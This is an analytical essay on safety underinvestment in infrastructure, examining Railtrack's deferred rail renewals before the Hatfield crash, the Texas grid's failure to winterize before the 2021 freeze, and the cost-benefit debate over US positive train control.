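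Tom Winsor became rail regulator in July 1999 and told Railtrack the next month to reduce the number of rail breaks significantly. A minister told Parliament that Winsor regarded the figures for 1998–99 and 1999–2000 as prima facie evidence that the company was breaching its license (Hansard, 2000). About two months before the derailment, Winsor published a comparison with other railways, which weakens the traffic defense. He found that Railtrack tolerated "large numbers of defects" and performed significantly worse than comparable networks, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*.

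Railtrack had recorded more than 4,000 broken rails in the five years before Hatfield. Nearly all of them caused only delays, so the track managers' experience suggested that a broken rail was just a nuisance.

### Six months beside the track

The rail at Welham Green, on a curve just south of Hatfield, failed from a kind of metal fatigue called gauge corner cracking. Wheels pressing and sliding on the inner edge of a rail open fine cracks in its surface. These cracks may stay shallow and cause pieces of steel to flake off, or they may turn downward. Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?* explains that at Welham Green a crack reached the base of the rail, and about 30 meters of the rail shattered.

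British Rail's researchers had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s. According to Kemp's account of the official inquiry, a letter in December 1999 warned that Railtrack's own specification did not adequately guard against it. North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local history that draws on a book by Adrian Gray, reports that a cracked rail in Durham alarmed Railtrack's engineers in late 1999. Early in 2000 they reviewed the entire East Coast Main Line and ranked the curves at Hatfield and Welham Green among the highest priorities.

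Replacement of the Welham Green rail was planned for May 2000, then judged urgent and moved up to April. The new rail arrived on April 28, but work at the neighboring Hatfield site overran, and the Welham Green job was postponed repeatedly, eventually to early 2001. Railway Gazette (2005) reported that prosecutors blamed the delay partly on a dispute over possessions, the periods when engineers close a line to work on it. Prosecutors said the fault was first identified 21 months before the crash. Rail Magazine puts it at 11 months, but Railtrack had ample warning either way.

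Railtrack could have slowed the trains while it waited, but it imposed no speed limit. Cutting the speed from 115 to 60 mph over one mile adds about half a minute to a journey, plus the time lost in braking and speeding up again. The investigation board's final report, published in 2006 and quoted by the North Mymms History Project, described a bias toward decisions driven by train performance and a marked reluctance to impose speed limits. Balfour Beatty's staff inspected the curve every week, but often from beside the track, because anyone standing on it had only four seconds between seeing an express and its arrival. The board blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage inspection and maintenance properly, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty.

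Prosecutors at the trial of five managers also alleged that the paperwork hid the backlog. About 200 faults had accumulated in the first 43 miles out of London. In June 2000, prosecutors said, a Railtrack engineer and a Balfour Beatty director agreed to reset the deadlines for overdue repairs (Clement (2005), in *Hatfield rail fault 'known for 21 months'*). The managers denied the charges and the court cleared them all, so this remains one side's account. If it is right, a list of overdue work that summer would have been short, although the rails were no better than before.

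Welham Green is a stronger case of underinvestment than most by the test set out at the start, because the engineers knew which rail was bad and had ranked it as urgent, and a temporary speed limit would have cost little.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

For a whole network the effect of deferral is slower and harder to see. Suppose that rails last thirty years and that a railway has equal lengths of every age. One-thirtieth of its rails, or 3.3%, falls due each year. If the company renews only 2% a year, always starting with the oldest, then over the first thirty years

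overdue share after t years = t × (3.33% − 2%)

After ten years, 13% of the network is overdue. If the full program costs £300 million a year, the company spends £180 million, has £120 million more cash every year, and shows no sign of trouble in its accounts. There is little to see on the track either, since even the oldest rail is only four years overdue.

Clearing the backlog over the next ten years means renewing 4.7% a year at a cost of £420 million, more than twice what the company is used to paying, and closing more track to do the work. If the company keeps renewing 2% a year, the overdue share levels off at 40% after thirty years, and some rails eventually stay in place for fifty years.

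Growing traffic can create a backlog even when the company spends its full budget. If rails wear out after carrying a certain weight of trains, 30% more traffic cuts a thirty-year life to 23 years. The railway then has to renew 4.3% of its rails each year, which costs £390 million instead of the original £300 million. Railtrack was in a similar position because its charges were set in 1995 and traffic rose faster than planners had expected, so it could meet the spending forecast and still fall behind on renewals.

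Replacing rails by age would not have prevented the Hatfield derailment, however. The rails at Welham Green were laid in 1995 to replace rails from 1982. A thirty-year schedule would have kept them in place until 2025, but fast trains on the curve had worn them out in about five years.

### Why a safety budget needs condition records

Railtrack had decided to renew assets, particularly signals, according to their condition instead of their age. This can save a great deal of money by leaving sound equipment in place and finding rails like the one at Welham Green, but it works only if the company knows the condition of its equipment. Railtrack and its contractors kept local records, but for many kinds of asset the company could not combine them into a national picture. The regulator told the National Audit Office that the information was not yet good enough to use this approach without risking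 unexpected failures.

Railtrack had reservations about detailed national monitoring and wanted the regulator to focus on results such as delays. The auditors objected that signals, bridges and stations can deteriorate considerably before any train is late.

Without condition records, a manager cannot estimate how much replacing a particular rail would lower the chance of an accident, so she cannot say which mile to renew first or how much money would be enough. A bigger budget then pays for more work, but not necessarily on the rails that most need it. With good records, she can also apply a cheap temporary measure, such as a speed limit, where it is needed.

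### The capability trap

Backlogs tend to be self-reinforcing, a pattern Repenning and Sterman call a capability trap. People under pressure to raise output put off maintenance and improvement, the equipment or process gets worse, and the extra failures leave even less time for prevention.

Suppose a depot has 100 crew shifts a week. Urgent repairs take 40, and the other 60 go to preventive work, which is just enough to keep the number of faults steady. Each weekly preventive shift that crews skip for a year permanently adds a fifth of a shift to weekly urgent repairs. After a hard winter, repairs settle at 45 shifts. Only 55 remain for prevention, so repairs rise to 46 the next year and about 47 the year after. In the tenth year they take 71. Five extra shifts a week would have stopped the increase at the start. After ten years, the depot needs 31 extra to stop it, and more to recover.

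Nobody in this example makes an obvious mistake, since a broken rail has to be fixed before one that may break next year. Renewing the track to escape this pattern is also unattractive, because the track has to be closed and trains run late before service improves. Repenning and Sterman's *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a study of one firm's attempt to improve two of its main processes, found that the delay between investing and seeing the reward helped determine whether improvement succeeded. Railtrack's contracts made that delay more expensive by charging the company for late trains during the work.

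Some of what happened on the East Coast line fits the pattern. Overrunning repairs at one curve delayed urgent work on the next, and Railtrack complained in its reconciliation statement that growing traffic made the work increasingly difficult. But Repenning and Sterman did not study Railtrack, and in 1999–2000 the company did considerably more track work than it had forecast because rails were breaking. The number of breaks fell slightly that year, and Railtrack may have begun to escape the trap by the time of the crash.

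### What the crisis cost

After the derailment, Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks. It imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions and started replacing rails across the country. The disruption lasted more than a year. Train companies lost an estimated 19% of their revenue in the year after the crash, and the freight company EWS canceled up to 400 trains a week. One estimate put the cost to the British economy at £6 million a day, though it probably did not stay that high for a full year.

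Railtrack's own bill for costs and compensation was £733 million, which turned a £199 million profit into a £534 million loss for the year to March 2001. The company asked the government for money and, in May 2001, paid its shareholders a dividend of £137 million. In October 2001 it went into administration at the insistence of the transport secretary, Stephen Byers. Network Rail, which pays no dividends, took over the network a year later.

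Railtrack and the regulator had never agreed how much rail to renew, so nobody can compare the cost of the renewals the company had postponed with the £733 million bill. The bill was more than the £663 million cost of maintaining the entire network for a year, and more than half of annual spending on renewals. The replacement for the rail that broke had already reached the site.

Much of this cost came from the response to the accident, and part of that response was an overreaction. One more broken rail was little evidence that the average rail had become more dangerous, but the crash did show Railtrack that its inspections and priorities could leave a known bad rail in use. Railtrack had no reliable way to tell which rails were safe, so slowing trains widely was a defensible first step. If it had known the condition of its track, it could have slowed trains only at the worst sites. The restrictions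 also put some passengers at greater risk, because they drove instead, and driving is much more dangerous per mile than taking a train.

The criminal fines came late and were small by comparison. In October 2005 a judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liabilities, £3.5 million (Network Rail (2005)). The next year the Court of Appeal cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million (Taylor (2006), *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m*). The final fines totaled 1.5% of Railtrack's bill. Railtrack's shareholders paid none of these fines, because Railtrack, which had made the decisions, no longer ran the railway. According to Railway Gazette, the jury that cleared the individual managers accepted the argument that the structure created at privatization was seriously flawed.

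### Condition reporting and the renewals deferred now

In April 2001, the regulator changed Railtrack's license to require a yearly report on the network's condition, starting in April 2002. Network Rail inherited this duty and took maintenance back from contractors. Its chairman told The Engineer that it had also moved from "find and fix" to "predict and prevent". Independent reviewers now checked the figures, as the auditors had recommended in 2000. One review, published by the Office of Rail and Road, recorded 322 broken rails in 2004–05, about a third of the 1998–99 figure, so heavier traffic had evidently not made 900 a year unavoidable. Kemp attributes the improvement to a much larger program of rail replacement and grinding, and says that it required a 200% increase in subsidy.

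Network Rail now reports a Composite Sustainability Index, which tracks how much useful life remains in its assets. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explained in its *Annual Assessment of Network Rail 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025* (2025) that limited funding would mean less renewal and more life-extending repair over the five years to March 2029. The index fell by 0.4% in the first of those years, as planned. By January 2026 a minister was forecasting a fall of 2.6% by the end of the period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Network Rail* (2026).

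Network Rail then cut the plan back. The Office of Rail and Road reported in its *Annual assessment of Network Rail 2025 to 2026* (2026) that Network Rail expected to complete only 83% of its original five-year volume of renewals in England and Wales. The shortfall is about ten months of planned work, on top of the decline the original plan already allowed. Network Rail will probably miss its target for asset condition. The regulator said the deferrals would raise future costs and, without countermeasures, could lead to more failures and worse safety in the long term. It also noted a shift from planned to reactive work, which is how a capability trap begins, and asked for better evidence of how Network Rail would limit the decline.

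Network Rail has no shareholders demanding dividends, yet it has also deferred renewals, so private ownership cannot be the whole explanation. Its plan for England and Wales started out costing more than the available funding, and inflation added more than £2 billion of pressure to the budget. Network Rail closed the gap mainly by cutting renewals. Its Scottish plan has stayed stable over the same period and has not needed renewals cuts to cope with inflation.

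## The Texas power grid and the winter storms of 2011 and 2021

In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants across Texas and led to more than seven hours of rolling blackouts. Federal investigators advised plant owners on how to prepare for the next freeze, but nobody required them to follow the advice. In February 2021, a longer freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, some for four days, and at least 210 people died.

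PG&E and Railtrack received their income in advance, at prices set by a regulator. Texas plant owners compete and earn money mainly by selling electricity. They have to recover the cost of weatherization (insulation, heating cables and other protection against cold) from a few days of very high prices that may come decades apart.

### How a Texas power plant earns money

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and the wholesale market that serve about 90% of the state's electricity demand, but it owns no power plants. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, ERCOT is the only American grid operator without a capacity market or a similar arrangement that pays owners to keep plants ready whether or not anyone needs the power.

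ERCOT relies instead on high prices when power is scarce. In 2021 the price rose automatically as spare capacity shrank, reaching $9,000 per megawatt-hour (about what a household uses in a month) once spare capacity fell below 2,000 megawatts (MW). A 500 MW plant that sold power at that price through the 70.5 hours of blackouts would have taken in $317 million. That looks like more than enough to pay for insulation and heaters.

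Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021), in *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization*, tested whether the incentive to winterize was large enough. They simulated how the 2021 power system would have performed in the weather of 1950 to 2021, and how much a protected plant would have earned. They estimated that protecting gas plants and the wells that supply them would cost about $450 million per gigawatt (1,000 MW). The first gigawatt protected would earn an average of $1.06 billion over thirty years, and protection would remain profitable on average up to about the fifteenth gigawatt.

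Winterizing power plants carries a large financial risk that the average return doesn't show. *Risk of winterization cost explains unpreparedness of Texan power system* describes how the team drew 10,000 thirty-year periods from the weather record. Winterizing the first gigawatt lost money in about 16% of these periods, and winterizing the tenth lost money in 36%. By the team's account, an owner who does nothing risks only equipment damage and minor fines. This probably understates the risk for owners who have already sold their power, since they may have to buy replacement power at the storm price. But owners who winterize a plant can't be sure it will get any gas.

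Even the highest price of electricity was a small fraction of its value. Gruber and colleagues divided a $130 billion estimate of the storm's cost by the electricity not delivered and got about $87,000 per MWh, nearly ten times the price cap, so most of the loss was an externality.

Each owner also earns less from weatherizing a plant as other owners weatherize theirs. In the simulation, the fourteenth gigawatt of gas capacity brings in $0.52 billion, half as much as the first, because each plant that keeps running eases the shortage that raises the price. If owners had protected enough plants to prevent the blackout, the price would have been at $9,000 for little or no time, and they would have earned little or nothing at that price to pay for the protection.

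Mays, Craig and colleagues explain the underinvestment by assuming that investors dislike risk and cannot trade all of it away. An owner might weatherize if it could exchange its uncertain storm earnings for a steady yearly payment. If nobody will make that trade, the owner carries the whole risk. Their possible remedies include requiring electricity retailers to contract for power in advance and compensating customers for power they do not receive.

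### The warnings of 1989 and 2011

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power and gas, investigated the 2011 blackouts with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. Their *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) found that 193 generating units in ERCOT's area failed or lost output in two days. At the worst point, about a third of the fleet was unavailable. The blackouts affected 3.2 million customers.

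Before the 2011 storm, ERCOT's nominal winter capacity was 57% above its forecast peak demand, but nobody had checked how much of it could run in severe cold. Many plants in the South stand in the open so that they do not overheat in summer, which leaves their pipes and instruments exposed. Frozen instruments were the largest single problem during the storm, affecting 61 generating units.

Cold weather had already forced ERCOT to order its first system-wide rolling blackouts in December 1989. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's electricity industry, then recommended better winter protection. Its recommendations were not mandatory, and over the years plant owners stopped following them. Of the generating units that failed in 1989, 43 were still in service in 2011, and 26 of those had problems again. The investigators also listed severe cold in 1983, 2003, 2006,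 2008 and 2010.

By 2011, owners had strong warning signs, in some cases from the same units. FERC and NERC advised them to inspect heating cables and insulation before each winter, put up windbreaks, train staff, and find out the lowest temperature at which each plant could run. They also recommended that new plants be able to run at the lowest temperature on record nearby. The investigators judged that in many cases the fixes "would not be unduly expensive".

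### Ten years of voluntary weatherization

In June 2011, Texas passed a law that required power plants to report their emergency procedures and the state commission to review them, but it did not require weatherization. FERC and NERC urged states to consider mandatory winter plans, penalties, and a signed statement from senior managers that the plans were accurate. NERC's staff also intended to propose a mandatory standard for the whole country.

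Owners objected to the cost. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) quotes comments on the proposed standard. One commenter wrote that "it may be another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude" and wanted proof that the benefits would always exceed the cost, so that scarce money could go to other programs. Others wanted the market to pay for the work.

The next severe winter storm hit Texas in 2021, only ten years after the 2011 storm. In January 2018, cold weather had brought the grid in neighboring states close to blackouts, and a 2019 report on that event again called for a mandatory cold-weather standard. FERC approved one in August 2021, six months after the Texas disaster, and it took effect in April 2023. It was the first standard to require generator owners across the country to keep winter plans.

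Before the 2021 storm, Texas required plants to have a winter plan and follow it, but it set no minimum content for the plan and no deadline for finishing the work. About 82% of the companies that submitted a declaration of winter preparation to ERCOT then had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. Signing a declaration took little effort, and nobody could tell from it whether the heating cables worked.

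### February 2021

By January 28, 2021, ERCOT's meteorologist was warning that mid-February could be as cold as the 2011 storm. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of February 14, and plants began failing in large numbers that night. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it stays too low for too long, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage. Early on February 15, the frequency stayed below the threshold for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine, about 17,000 MW more generation could have disconnected, possibly blacking out the entire Texas grid.

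ERCOT's operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers, and the cuts reached 20,000 MW by that evening. An average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. Some utilities could not rotate the blackouts because all their other circuits served hospitals, water plants and similar facilities, so the same homes stayed dark for days. ERCOT could import only about 1,220 MW from its neighbors, while the grid to the east, which had far more connections, imported nearly 13,000 MW at its peak.

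Across Texas and the neighboring states hit by the 2021 storm, 1,045 generating units failed, lost output or did not start. Freezing caused 44.2% of these problems and fuel shortages 31.4%, mostly a lack of natural gas. Engineers could have planned for such cold, since Dallas reached −2°F in 2021 and had reached −1°F in 1989. In 81% of the freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum at which the unit was supposed to be able to run. ERCOT's worst-case plan had assumed that 14 gigawatts of conventional plants would be unavailable, but about 30 gigawatts were, according to the economist Peter Cramton, who sat on ERCOT's board at the time.

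Gas and electricity failures made each other worse. Wells froze, so power plants ran short of fuel. Utilities then cut power to wells and processing plants, which reduced the gas supply further. In *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2026) conclude that no single problem explains the disaster, but that the failure to identify and address fuel supply risks was a major contributor.

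Part of the 2021 failure would have cost very little to prevent, so high cost cannot explain why that part happened. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, whose power they try not to cut. The 2011 investigators had found that gas facilities were generally missing from these lists, and ten years later most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed still had no protection. The state's gas regulator blamed this partly on the application form, which told "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers, not to use it.

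### Was weatherization worth its cost?

Two months after the storm, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas tried to answer this. Golding, Kumar and Mertens, in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, worked out how much Texas could reasonably spend each year to avoid another such blackout:

1. They valued a lost megawatt-hour at $6,733 for businesses, based on the output that electricity helps produce, and at $117.60 for households.
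2. The blackouts averaged about 14,000 MW over 70.5 hours, which is 987,000 MWh.
3. Combining these figures gave a loss of $4.3 billion.
4. Texas has subzero temperatures about once a decade, so they divided by ten. Any set of measures that prevented the loss for up to $430 million a year would be worth buying.

They then estimated that weatherizing new gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year. Equipment to protect all 162 gas-fired plants would have a one-time cost of up to $95 million, based on the 2011 investigators' figure of $50,000 to $500,000 per plant. If that equipment lasts ten years, the two together cost at most about $210 million a year, half the limit. The economists did not price protection for wind turbines. Heated blades are expensive and cannot be retrofitted.

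The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and changing one at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | Most that is worth spending per year |
|---|---|
| The economists' own | $430 million |
| Weatherization prevents only half the loss | $215 million |
| A storm this bad comes once in 37 years | $116 million |
| The loss is $80 billion, the low end of an early estimate of total damage | $8 billion |

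The size of the loss matters most. The household value of $117.60 per MWh is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to an ordinary electricity price. At that rate, all the power lost in the storm would have been worth only $116 million, which leaves out burst pipes, the danger of freezing at home, and the deaths. Valuing 210 lives at $10 million each, a round figure close to what American agencies use, would add $2.1 billion. The $80 billion to $130 billion estimate includes indirect losses and is very uncertain, but even a quarter of its low end would justify spending $2 billion a year.

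Gruber and colleagues found nine severe shortages in 71 years of weather, about one every eight years, which supports the once-a-decade assumption. But the 2021 freeze was unusually long, and they expect one that long only about once in 37 years. If only storms that long counted, and the loss were $4.3 billion, the $210 million program would not pay for itself.

The economists also implicitly assumed that weatherization would prevent the entire loss. In simulations from *An Open-source Model for Simulation and Corrective Measure Assessment* (2021), protecting 60% of generating units cut undelivered energy by 96%. Protecting 10 gigawatts of capacity cut it by 29%, and protecting 20 gigawatts cut it by half. A gigawatt of new transmission lines to other grids reduced undelivered energy by more than twice as much as the average gigawatt protected in the 10-gigawatt program.

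Costs are uncertain too. Gruber and colleagues estimate that winterizing plants and their gas supply costs $450 million per gigawatt. For 15 gigawatts, that comes to about $440 million a year if owners spread the cost over thirty years at 5% interest, slightly more than the Dallas limit. Counting only lost output, a full program would have come close to breaking even. It was clearly worthwhile if damage to homes and water supplies and loss of life are included. Winterizing the plants where it cost least and listing gas sites as critical were worthwhile on either measure.

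### Why the state did not act after 2011

If plant owners had too little reason to weatherize, the legislature could have required it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, offer one explanation for why governments tend not to. Using data on natural disasters, federal spending and election returns, they found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

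Voters know when they have received disaster relief, but a voter whose lights stay on in a cold week can't tell that an insulated pipe was the reason. In Texas, politicians' incentive to prevent blackouts was probably even weaker. The 2011 blackouts lasted hours, and a weatherization mandate would have imposed immediate costs on power and gas companies for a benefit that might come after the next few elections.

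Healy and Malhotra studied federal spending and presidential elections, so applying their finding to a state law on private companies is an inference. However, a later survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Both findings can be right, because voters may favor preparedness in a survey and still not reward politicians for it when they vote.

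### Mandatory standards and inspections

The scale of the 2021 disaster prompted Texas to pass a law that June requiring winter standards for power plants and for the gas facilities that supply them. ERCOT inspects the plants, and the state can fine owners up to $1 million a day if they break the rules and fail to fix the problem.

Unlike a post-incident penalty, such a fine can apply before anyone has lost power, because an inspector can find a broken heating cable in December. The maximum fine is also large compared with the cost of complying. By the Dallas figures, equipment for the most expensive gas plants costs about $590,000, less than one day's maximum fine. But if owners have time to fix a fault after an inspector finds it, they lose little by waiting for the inspection. Frequent inspections therefore matter more than the maximum fine, and they have to happen before the coldest weather.

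Gas has been harder to regulate. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which oversees oil and gas despite its name, wrote the rules for gas facilities. The Cato Institute says the commissioners are often friendly to the industry and reports claims that the rules contain substantial loopholes. Any such loopholes could undo some of the work at power plants, since even a well-insulated plant needs fuel.

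The first serious test came around Christmas 2022. Golding (2023), in *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events*, reported that power plants and gas facilities again failed in the cold, but there were no rolling blackouts. He credited new regulations, weatherization standards and operating changes with fixing many weaknesses, but said critical gaps remained. Kearney (2023), in *Texas electrical grid still at risk in extreme weather*, reported for Reuters that the Dallas Fed called for stronger enforcement of the standards.

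ERCOT also got through cold spells in January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering blackouts, though demand exceeded the 2021 record both times. This is encouraging but does not show how much the standards contributed. None of these cold spells lasted as long as the 2021 freeze, and by 2025 the grid had many more solar farms and batteries. Batteries are especially useful on winter mornings, when demand peaks before the sun is high.

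On February 10, 2011, eight days after the rolling blackouts, the cold returned to Texas and ERCOT met a new record winter demand without cutting anyone off, but this good result was misleading. The investigators attributed it partly to repairs and temporary protection still in place and partly to milder temperatures and lighter winds, and similar equipment froze again in 2021.

A run of winters without blackouts is also weak evidence by itself. If severe freezes come at the rate in Gruber and colleagues' simulation, the five winters after the disaster had a 51% chance of passing without one, even if nobody had weatherized anything. A much better test would compare how many plants fail at a given temperature and wind speed before and after the standards. This would separate the effect of the rules from the effects of mild weather and new capacity, and inspectors could learn from it even in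 years without blackouts.

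## Automatic train braking in the United States: was the delay underinvestment?

American railroads spent decades putting off installing a system that brakes a train automatically when its crew makes a mistake, and about 300 people died in accidents it could have prevented. Yet when Congress ordered the railroads to install it, government analysts calculated it would cost about twenty times what its safety benefits were worth. If they were right, the delay was not underinvestment, because the system would have cost more than it was worth, even counting everyone's losses.

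### What positive train control does

The system is called positive train control. A computer on the locomotive uses satellite positioning and a map of the line to work out where the train is. Devices beside the track send the computer the state of signals and switches by radio, and a central office sends it speed limits and the train's permission to proceed. The computer keeps calculating the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes if the engineer does not slow down in time.

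The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which regulates railroad safety, lists four kinds of accident that the system is designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering track where crews are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It is not designed to prevent a derailment on a broken rail, like the one at Hatfield. It also does not stop trains from hitting cars at road crossings or people walking on the tracks, and these two kinds of accident cause most deaths on American railroads.

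### From Darien to Chatsworth

On August 20, 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 45. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later counted this as the first of 154 accidents it investigated that positive train control would have prevented. According to the magazine Trains, those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883.

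However, it would be unfair to say the railroads refused the system for fifty years. A columnist in Railway Age points out that in 1970 the NTSB asked the agency only to study whether it could require automatic control at places where passenger trains meet. The digital radios and small computers that made the modern system possible arrived in the mid-1980s. The railroads tested two early versions with some success but dropped them because of the cost.

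According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the agency told Congress in 1994 that safety benefits alone could not justify a mandate. It held to that view after further studies in 1999 and 2004, and put about $40 million into trials instead. Between 2000 and 2002, Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, installed one system from New Haven to Boston and on some fast stretches south of New York. In December 2006 the freight railroad BNSF won approval to use another on 35 sections of its network.

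Two accidents then built political support for a mandate. In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train. A tank car broke open and released about 60 tons of chlorine, which killed nine people. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a stop signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25. President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act five weeks later. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines with regular passenger service, and on the largest freight railroads' busier lines that carried any chemical poisonous to inhale.

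### The cost-benefit analysis

Congress left the detailed rules to the agency, which had to publish an estimate of their costs and benefits. The estimate covered twenty years and valued each life saved at $6 million. It also counted the benefits of avoiding injuries, property damage, delays, evacuations and cleanup. The agency discounted future costs and benefits at two different yearly rates, because a dollar in the future is worth less than a dollar today.

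| | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over 20 years | $13.21 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Safety benefits over 20 years | $674 million | $440 million |
| Cost per dollar of safety benefit | $19.60 | $21.70 |

Maintenance makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost at the lower rate. The ratio ranges from about 14 under the agency's most optimistic cost assumptions to about 37 under its most pessimistic. The agency wrote that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" but that the law gave it no choice.

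At the 3% rate, preventing deaths and injuries accounts for $473 million of the benefits, and everything else for about $201 million. For the benefits to cover the system's cost, the value placed on preventing deaths and injuries would have to be 27 times as high, or about $165 million per life.

The agency may have underestimated the number of deaths, but not by nearly enough to change the answer. Its figures imply that a fully working system would save about four lives a year. The NTSB's record suggests about six, and a Senate committee report put the number at seven. Even if all the benefits were doubled, the costs would still be ten times as high as the benefits.

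The cost estimate, however, proved too low. The agency expected the equipment to cost $5.5 billion and put the upper limit at $9.4 billion. By 2015 the railroads expected to spend more than $12.5 billion, according to *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney 2016), a study from the Mercatus Center, which generally favors less regulation. When the work was finished, Courthouse News put the total at roughly $15 billion.

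### Would the money have saved more lives elsewhere?

Positive train control costs about $880 million a year when spread evenly over the twenty years. For that money, a safety program that barely passed the agency's own test of $6 million per life saved would save about 147 lives a year. Positive train control saves the equivalent of seven or eight, with injuries and damage converted to lives at the same rate.

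Railroads had other dangers to work on. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Safer Railroading* (2021) found that total railroad deaths fell 45% between 1991 and 2012 and then rose 31%. Better crossings and fences can prevent some deaths that automatic braking cannot. Cheaper measures had also worked against crew mistakes. A congressional summary that Ellig and Horney cite credits employee training with a 91% fall in accidents caused by human error between 1978 and 2005, though training was probably not the only cause.

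A weakness in this argument is that nobody offered the railroads a choice between automatic braking and $880 million a year of safer crossings. Without the law, they would probably have spent most of the money on locomotives, track and dividends. The comparison shows that Congress could have bought more safety for the same money, but it doesn't show that the railroads would have done so.

### What the estimate left out

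The agency's estimate excluded business benefits, which it considered too uncertain. If dispatchers knew exactly where every train was, they could pace trains to save fuel and deliver freight more punctually, and some customers would switch from trucks to trains. That switch would also save lives on highways, because freight is much less likely to cause an accident by rail than by road. In a separate calculation, the agency put these extra benefits at $14.1 billion over twenty years at the 3% rate, slightly more than the cost, and $6.3 billion at the 7% rate, about two-thirds of the cost.

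If those figures are right, the railroads may well have underinvested. The agency's 2004 study assumed that competition would force them to pass about 80% of any productivity gains on to customers. It also reported that railroads wanted a 20% return on investments. At that rate, a dollar a year for twenty years is worth $4.87 today, compared with $14.88 at 3%. A railroad could therefore reject a system that was worth having for the country.

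Ellig and Horney reply that nobody needs a mandate if business benefits persuade railroads to install the system, but this overlooks the share of those benefits that goes to customers and other road users. A better objection is that most of the benefits were speculative. They depended on extra software that the law did not require, and at least two large railroads had already tried and failed to build precise dispatching systems. The agency also warned that cautious braking software might reduce the number of trains a line could carry in the early years.

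The estimate may also have omitted a catastrophe worse than any on record, such as a chlorine release in the middle of a city. It did include "headline" accidents, which made up 41% of the benefits. To close the gap of about $835 million a year, the system would have to prevent one additional disaster per century costing about $84 billion, equivalent to 14,000 deaths. Such a disaster is not impossible, but railroads could also reduce the risk by sending chlorine around cities or using stronger tank cars.

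Finally, people may fear train crashes more than other dangers, since passengers can do nothing to protect themselves. A government may reasonably spend more to prevent 25 deaths in one collision than 25 separate deaths on the roads, but spending 27 times as much is harder to defend.

### Philadelphia, 2015

On May 12, 2015, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph, more than twice the 50 mph limit, and derailed. Eight people died and about 200 were injured. Amtrak had installed positive train control on that stretch of track but had not yet turned it on, and the legal deadline was seven months away.

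The accident strengthens the case that the delay was underinvestment on busy passenger lines. Amtrak had been running the same kind of system elsewhere on the route for more than a decade, and most of the money for this curve had already been spent. Amtrak later settled with the victims for $265 million, equal to about six years of the safety benefits the agency had estimated for the entire country.

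But one such crash every ten years would add only about $27 million a year to the benefits, and the national system would still cost twelve times what it saved. The accident also shows the value of a cheaper safeguard, an older speed-control system that already slowed trains approaching the curve from the other direction. Amtrak had not set it up for northbound trains because their normal approach speed was too low to overturn them on the curve. After the derailment, regulators ordered Amtrak to extend it to northbound trains, and Amtrak did so within days.

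Positive train control was probably overdue on fast, crowded passenger routes and excessive on many freight lines. A smaller program in the 1990s might have saved more lives than the national one, for much less money.

### A mandate passed after a crash

Congress was working on the mandate before the Chatsworth collision. A member introduced the bill in May 2007, and both chambers had passed versions of it by August 2008. The collision sped up the last steps. The House approved the final text twelve days later, and the Senate a week after that.

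Congress therefore had time to weigh the costs, but there is little sign that it did. Ellig and Horney read six hearings and two committee reports from the years before the law. They found one witness who mentioned the agency's 2004 study, and no comparison with other ways to reduce human error. The law also funded crossings and programs against trespassing, but nobody had compared what each would achieve per dollar. The vote is poor evidence that the public valued these lives at $165 million each, since the legislators had not seen that price.

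The rules then covered lines where the system would do little good. After the railroads sued, the agency changed its rules in 2012 to let them leave out lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals by the end of 2015. This spared the railroads new costs on about 10,000 miles. The agency estimated that the change would save $818 million at a 3% discount rate and give up at most $39 million in safety benefits.

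A disaster can increase a safety budget that had been too small, but it also directs the money toward preventing a repeat of that disaster. Safety staff who want to avoid this need to rank and cost their projects beforehand, while nobody is in a hurry.

### The deadline that moved

The agency warned in 2010 that the 2015 deadline was tight and that rushing would raise costs, because suppliers had to develop new software and railroads would have to pay overtime. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors, reported that most railroads expected to miss the deadline, and GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reported the same. As the deadline approached, railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress postponed the deadline in October 2015, two months before it was due to take effect.

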